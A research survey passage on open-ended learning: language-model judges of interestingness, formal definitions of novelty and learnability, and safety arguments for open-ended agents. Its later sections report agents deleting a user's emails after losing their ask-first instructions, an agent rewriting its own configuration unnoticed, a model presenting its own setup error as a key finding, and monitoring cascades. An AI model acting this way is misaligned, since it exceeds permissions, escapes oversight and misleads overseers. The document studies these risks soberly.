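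The second test was to identify which definitions contributors had marked as important. The judge ranked the marked definition above an unmarked one in only 55% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The simple measurements reached only 61%, and counting how later work had used each definition gave 68%. Definitions are perhaps the nearest thing in mathematics to stepping stones, because mathematicians value them largely for what they make possible later. It seems hard for any judge to tell a definition's eventual value from its form.

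The judges were open models from 2024, and a current model might do better on both tests. It would have less room to improve at judging definitions if the information needed isn't available. Gangloff therefore suggests that an agent should keep new definitions provisionally, much as an archive keeps stepping stones, and judge them by their use.

### A judge that doesn't know the learner

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but question how far it will generalize, because a machine's architecture and knowledge differ so much from a person's. For instance, a person might tell a legged robot to practise standing before hopping, even if its springy legs make hopping easier.

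Using the same model as both judge and learner would not solve this. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that current language models have no special insight into what they could still learn to compress, so they judge data for themselves much as they would for any other learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that a model can distinguish promising directions from dead ends in areas that human intuition does not yet cover.

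OMNI partly addresses this already, because it determines what the agent can learn by measuring the agent's own learning progress and uses the language model only to remove tasks that seem pointless. Zhang and colleagues also propose giving the model the agent's record. In their example, an agent has learned to handle several delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its learning progress on eggs is zero, so a formula would exclude the task, while a model might infer that the agent is nearly ready for it. Their early tests suggest that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could take such results into account.

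This answer works best for tasks that resemble things people know about. It also leaves the model's rejections untested. No agent trains on the tasks that OMNI-EPIC discards as uninteresting, so nobody finds out what an agent would have learned from them. Researchers could check this by training copies of an agent on samples of accepted and rejected tasks, with the same budget, and comparing how quickly the copies learn a new set of tasks. None of the experiments above did this.

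### Pleasing the judge

Because of Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimizes against it. They give the example of a task generator trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. After that training, a high rating might be weak evidence that a task is interesting.

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on what the system can change. In Crafter, the researchers wrote the list of tasks, so the agent could not make a task such as collecting wood sound more interesting. OMNI-EPIC has more room for error because it generates tasks and then filters them by how interesting they seem. The search for stories had even more room for error because it made thousands of attempts and used the highest-scoring ones as examples for new attempts. Such a search can increasingly produce results that the judge overrates, even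 without any deception.

One remedy is to keep retraining the judge on human feedback about its decisions, which Zhang and colleagues call open-endedness with human feedback. Human fatigue would again be a problem, but a smaller one, because people would review only a sample. Woolley and Stanley's users improved a search of thousands of trials with only about 32 choices. Reviewers would also need to see some rejected tasks, or retraining could not correct the judge for rejecting useful stepping stones.

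Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Gangloff's two judges came from different companies but agreed closely. This may be because both were right about the theorems, but models trained on much the same text may also share its biases.

### Judgement in the models of 2026

Recent models show much better judgement on some research tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measure only the last two. A model gets one of eight machine-learning problems and proposes experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and the researchers compared each model with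 the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 43% as much computing to reach the same score. This ratio has doubled about every three months for the best models since December 2025, so evidence from GPT-3 or GPT-4 is a poor guide to how well a model could judge what is interesting now.

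But each of these problems came with a clear score, and an open-ended learner has none for whether a direction is worthwhile. In a variation on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. If the pattern holds up, good judgement depends a good deal on having a way to measure progress.

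The models were also worse than the experts at telling real results from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A model with this habit, used as a judge, could fill an archive with artifacts that scored well only by chance.

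Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify submissions by models and experts. None of the 540 model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts and the better models combined known methods, which may have been sensible with 40 hours of computing on one chip. The finding depends on the language model's judgement of novelty.

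TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, the part of research taste closest to interestingness. Some evidence of how models handle less clearly defined tasks comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the research organization Epoch AI's own work. The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An open-ended learner that made the same mistake would go on to explore a fault in its own experimental setup, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television.

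A follow-up in November tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Their work requires many skills at once, so a model that falls short may still judge well what is worth pursuing.

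## Defining novelty by an observer or by useful information, and what follows for safety

In OMNI, a language model acts as an observer that judges which tasks are interesting, but nothing in the system defines interestingness. Other researchers have built the observer into the definition of open-endedness, so whether an artifact counts as new depends on what a particular person or model can already predict. Researchers have also used these definitions as a starting point for arguments about whether people can keep open-ended systems safe.

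### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes and colleagues consider a system that produces artifacts one after another, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, which measures how badly an observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact number T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

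novelty: for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is the average over any randomness in the system. Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that the observer's prediction of any given future artifact improves as the observer sees more of the artifacts that come before it.

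The two conditions together exclude the noisy television. An observer of random static soon learns its statistics, and from then on no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the novelty condition isn't met. If the television keeps switching to new, unrelated kinds of noise, the surprises may continue, but the earlier noise doesn't help the observer predict the next kind, so the learnability condition isn't met.

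Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but for an engineering student they are novel and learnable. It can also depend on the period considered. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, produces little that is new after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

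*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to teamwork. The observer is an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and the artifacts are teammates that a second program generates. That program looks for teammates with high regret, the gap between what an ideal partner would achieve with a teammate and what the agent achieves. If the ideal partner would score 100 and the agent scores 60, the regret is 40, and the agent still has something to learn.

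Earlier work found that searching for regret alone often produces saboteurs, teammates that keep their partners' scores low. *ROTATE* therefore also rewards teammates that can do the task well with some partner. In two cooperative games, agents trained this way did substantially better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by earlier methods. This is good evidence for the training method, but no finite run can show that the stream of teammates would stay novel and learnable forever.

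### Goals that never run out

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, start from a weaker condition. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They call a learning problem open-ended if the agent's goals come from such a process. The process must then produce infinitely many different goals, because another new one always follows.

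Unlike Hughes and colleagues, they don't specify what makes something new to the observer or require the observer to learn anything. For example, suppose an agent gets the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. An undemanding observer may regard each number as a new goal, so the problem is open-ended under the weaker definition. But an observer who has noticed the rule can predict every later goal, so the sequence isn't novel in Hughes and colleagues' sense.

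Sigaud and colleagues themselves use the counting example, along with a robot that must travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. They suggest two ways to exclude such trivial cases. The first is to use a stricter observer who accepts only "interestingly new" goals, but this leaves interestingness undefined. The second is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals, as when a robot that has pursued only positions begins to pursue sounds. This requirement resembles the distinction between innovation and variation, but Sigaud and colleagues concede that a system could also keep inventing trivial kinds of goal.

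Their definition is also hard to test because it concerns an infinite future. They propose plotting how many new goals an agent has found and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even slowly, and never levels off. But over a short run, a curve that will rise slowly forever can look much like one that is about to level off.

### The digits of one random string

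Adding learnability excludes counting and static, but not every trivial system. In an invented example, a computer picks an endless string of random digits before the run and keeps it secret. Each output reveals one more digit, so output T is the first T digits. An observer who has seen t outputs knows the first t digits and can only guess the other T − t digits of output T. The table shows how many digits are missing.

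| Outputs seen so far | Missing from output 200 | Missing from output 300 | Missing from output 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 150 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 199 | 1 | 101 | 201 |

If the loss is the number of missing digits, it increases along every row, which makes the system novel, and decreases down every column, which makes it learnable. The string passes both tests forever, although the observer learns only more random digits from it.

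Correcting for length doesn't help, because the share of digits that are missing, 1 − t/T, also rises with T and falls with t. Hughes and colleagues offer an alternative definition based on how many bits the observer needs to store each artifact, but the string also meets that definition, because the missing digits are the part the observer can't compress.

The definition gives opposite answers for the same information depending on how the system presents the digits. If the system showed only one new digit at a time, every future digit would be equally hard to guess and the earlier ones would not help, so the system would fail both tests.

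### The choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues could reply that the example uses a badly chosen observer. In their definition, the observer's loss determines what is interesting, and it covers only the features the observer has chosen to learn about. They compare this to a research student who studies the methods in another laboratory's papers but ignores the font. An observer who cared only about how often each digit occurs would soon expect each about a tenth of the time, and the string would stop being novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider people the most important observers, and few people want to learn random digits. A person could not remember the digits for long either, and a system stops being learnable once the observer forgets its earlier outputs.

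The reply works for this example, but it shifts the difficulty to the choice of loss. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them. Somebody must therefore decide which features matter before seeing what the system produces. Choosing a behaviour description for novelty search poses much the same problem.

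They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree, where a reasonable observer is one that predicts roughly as Solomonoff induction does. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. Such observers might well agree about the string, but they would agree that it is novel and learnable, because they can't guess random digits either.

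Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage". Their example is the board game Go. Programs like AlphaZero, which learn by playing against themselves, long kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that experts could learn from. Other researchers later found strategies that beat such programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can therefore keep producing novel and learnable artifacts while missing something simple.

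### Counting only useful information

Zhu and Van Roy, who object that novel and learnable output need not make a learner any better, propose counting only information that helps it earn reward. They work with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Let θ be the unknown facts about the environment and A the agent's action. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

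B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the environment. The bit-equivalent is therefore the least an agent must know about its environment to earn that much. Zhu and Van Roy calculate in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, but the figures here are in bits.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of four boxes. A random guess earns 0.25 on average and needs no information, so the bit-equivalent of 0.25 is zero. Finding the prize every time takes 2 bits, enough to identify one box out of four, while finding it half the time takes about 0.2 bits. If each box also had 1,000 random digits printed on it, an agent that read all four would gain about 13,000 bits of information, but the bit-equivalents would change only if the digits helped to locate the prize.

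An environment is open-ended in Zhu and Van Roy's sense if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Most standard bandit problems do not meet this condition. If an agent has 1,024 options, ten yes-or-no answers can specify any one of them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No level of reward can therefore require more than 10 bits of knowledge, however complicated the environment is. This holds even if a single reward is an exact number with endless decimals, which would give the agent infinite information.

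Having infinitely many options isn't enough either. If learning about one option gives the agent no information about the others, the average bit-equivalent after T rounds is at most log₂ T, which is 10 bits after 1,024 rounds and only about 20 after a million.

### A bandit that always has more to teach

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a problem that passes, called the insatiable linear bandit. It is like an endless row of switches. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values plus random noise. The values are unknown at first and follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on.

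An agent that uses only the first 10 switches has 1,024 possible actions and so the same ceiling of 10 bits. But it can always add an eleventh, which raises the ceiling to 11 bits. What it has learned about the first 10 stays useful, because the rewards add up. An agent that knew the values of the first 10 switches could earn about 0.8 per round on average, and one that knew the first 1,000 could earn about 83. Each unit of average reward requires at least 2.9 bits of knowledge, so an agent whose average reward keeps rising must keep learning. Zhu and Van Roy prove the same result for a version in which each reward is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't depend on unlimited rewards.

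In this problem, an agent can also try to learn too much at once. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, draws one plausible set of values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. About 16% of the unexplored switches look good in any draw, so with an endless row the method would turn on infinitely many. Even if it considered only 1,000 unexplored switches, it would turn on about 159 and lose about 159 points, because their true values average −1. Restricting the method to a fixed number of switches brings back the ceiling, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that it succeeds if the number grows on a suitable schedule.

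The paper's two main stated limits are that its definition covers only bandit problems and that the designer has to supply the schedule. The first matters a great deal for open-ended learning because a bandit problem has no stepping stones. Every action is available from the start, and no action changes what the agent can do later.

The definition also needs a reward, but researchers turned to novelty partly because they had no reliable measure of progress. Given a reward, the bit-equivalent can separate useful knowledge from random digits, but it doesn't determine what is worth rewarding. An agent that tests one switch after another forever would still count as open-ended under this definition, although a person watching would soon lose interest.

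### Structure without a reward

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define epiplexity, a measure that excludes random digits without needing a reward. Like compression progress, it starts from the shortest total description of some data, but the model must also run within a set time. Epiplexity is the length of the model alone, so it measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power could learn from the data. It resembles sophistication with a time limit.

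The digit system has almost no useful information. The shortest description of its outputs consists of a short rule (repeat the last output and append a random digit) and the digits themselves. After a million outputs, the digits take about 3.3 million bits, but the rule is still the same length. The time limit also means that good pseudorandom numbers count as noise. A short program produces them, but an observer without its secret starting value can't find the pattern in any practical amount of time.

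Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's loss falls during training, and report that it is related to how well the training transfers to other kinds of data. They stress that it guarantees nothing about any particular task. For example, a long and intricate invented grammar could have high epiplexity and still be useless to a household robot.

*TerraLingua* (2026) provides experimental evidence that novelty can increase without a matching increase in accumulation. It describes communities of language-model agents that leave behind texts and other artifacts. Two of the conditions tested had higher rates of novelty than the standard one, but their artifacts scored lower on complexity, at 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68. The study attributes the extra novelty to noise, based on these scores and the length of the lines of descent between artifacts. The complexity score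 is an imperfect check because it includes how poorly a text compresses and how hard it is for a language model to predict, and random letters would score high on both.

### When a safety check goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, base a safety argument on Hughes and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, an observer who stops learning at some point will find a novel system's later artifacts increasingly hard to predict. The paper's example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Most may be harmless, but one could help somebody make a dangerous biological agent, and a person who examines the system at the start can't tell which discoveries will come. By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a fixed reward, which gives some idea of what it will try to do.

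Sheth and colleagues therefore treat safety as something that can change during a run. At time t, the observer estimates how much harm each future artifact would do and compares that estimate with an acceptable limit. The system may pass for one artifact and fail for a later one. Both estimates are made at time t, so a careful observer could foresee the failure. Their formula doesn't cover the more worrying case, in which the early estimate for the later artifact is wrong.

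The novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning, so it is mainly a reason not to check a system only once. In the digit example, someone who last checked after 100 outputs does not know 300 of the digits in output 400, while someone who has kept watching has only one unknown digit in each new output.

Learnability doesn't guarantee that an observer who has seen every earlier output can predict the next one. Suppose the system adds one digit to its first output, two to its second, and so on. The system is still novel and learnable, but the observer can't predict 400 digits of output 400. The definition requires earlier outputs to help predict later ones, but it doesn't limit how much remains unpredictable.

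Unpredictable artifacts also aren't necessarily dangerous. Random digits are completely unpredictable and do no harm. Few people can predict a strong Go program's next move, but everyone knows it will place a stone on the board. For safety, people need to be able to predict an artifact's harmful properties, and the novelty condition doesn't address whether they can. The argument from unpredictability to danger is stronger for a system that can act on the world in many ways, because nobody can list the harmful properties in advance.

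Sheth and colleagues describe several other risks. A system without a fixed goal is harder to steer, and guidance that worked early in a run may stop working as the system changes. Agents that are harmless separately may interact harmfully. Small differences can also grow over a long run, which makes it hard to reproduce an artifact or trace its origin. They also argue that no system can maximize safety, speed and novelty at once. Such a trade-off is plausible, but they neither derive nor measure it.

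The paper contains no experiments, and its practical evidence comes from reported incidents. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software lost its instructions to ask before acting when it shortened its working memory, and it began deleting a user's emails. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These cases show that agents can lose or rewrite their constraints over a long run. However, neither agent was open-ended in the formal sense, which Sheth and colleagues acknowledge by calling such behaviour a precursor. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the effects of seeking novelty.

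Sheth and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to limit how much more complex or novel each artifact may be than the last. In the digit example, this would mean allowing one new digit per output instead of 400. Another is to confine the search to behaviour close to what is known to be safe. A third is to have monitors that need little compute check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. The first two remedies could exclude stepping stones that lie far from anything familiar. The paper presents all of the remedies as directions for research, not as tested solutions.

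### Steering a system through its incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had already described a tension between creativity and control, without relying on a formal definition. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents come to pursue. Engineers building an image classifier want accuracy and can reward it directly, but in open-ended search the reward is usually a guess about what might eventually lead to something valuable. They compare the designer to someone who can influence inventions only indirectly, by regulating an economy or allocating research funds.

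Biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. In many arguments about AI safety, such a gap between what a process selects for and what its products pursue counts as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, such as art and justice, also came from pursuing more than reproduction, so some divergence may be desirable in open-ended search. This makes it harder to say what a safe outcome would be. However, evolution is only an analogy, and one successful case doesn't show how often such divergence turns out well.

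They find mixed evidence on whether people can control what an undirected process has created. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without solving the problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose experiments on small systems. One is to stop a search partway, make several copies that differ only in their later random choices, and measure how far they diverge. If the copies end up with similar kinds of artifact, early checks would better predict what the search produces later. Another is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing any that hit a wall. That would be a severe restriction in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, where most early robots hit walls. Ecoffet and colleagues report no results from such experiments and offer "few confident recommendations"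 because they consider the existing evidence inconclusive.

### Keeping people able to learn

Hughes and colleagues see learnability as part of the solution. If artifacts become too complex for people to understand, people can't oversee the system properly. They also can't learn from it, so by the paper's definition it is no longer open-ended for human observers. Anyone who wants it to stay open-ended for people therefore has a reason to keep it understandable. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems to explain their artifacts or teach people, and they regard this as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

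This argument is about what to build, and it doesn't establish that open-ended systems will be understandable. A system that becomes too hard for people to follow no longer counts as open-ended for them, but it keeps running and may still be open-ended for another observer, such as a more capable AI. A developer who uses an AI model to test for novelty and learnability could keep getting good results long after people can no longer follow the system. Hughes and colleagues recognize this risk and say that human observers must take priority for safety purposes.

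Learning to predict a system also gives only a limited understanding of it. Someone who studies AlphaZero's games could get better at predicting its moves without discovering the simple strategies that beat such programs. A safety inspector who learned only from a system's artifacts could miss similar weaknesses, because the artifacts may not cover every situation the system could face. Inspectors would still have to search for failures deliberately.

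### Experiments on agents that change themselves

There is more direct evidence that safety can decline as agents learn. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that improve by drawing on their own past experience. The agents consistently became less safe, even when the experience came from harmless tasks. The paper identifies experience focused on carrying out tasks as a main cause, and finds that stronger signals of this kind led to more unsafe behaviour. The experiments ran for up to 800 steps of self-improvement, so they do not show what would happen over much longer periods.

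*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studies similar risks in agents that change in several ways, including by updating their own model. It points out that when an agent generates its own training experience, developers have less control over the data and so fewer chances to add examples of safe behaviour.

These studies support the claim that a safety check can go out of date, which Sheth and colleagues defend mainly by argument. They don't show that selecting for novelty is the cause, because an agent that practises ordinary tasks may also lose its caution. To separate the effect of novelty selection from that of practice, researchers could run the same self-improving agent with and without a novelty score, give both versions the same amount of practice, and repeat the same safety tests at regular intervals.
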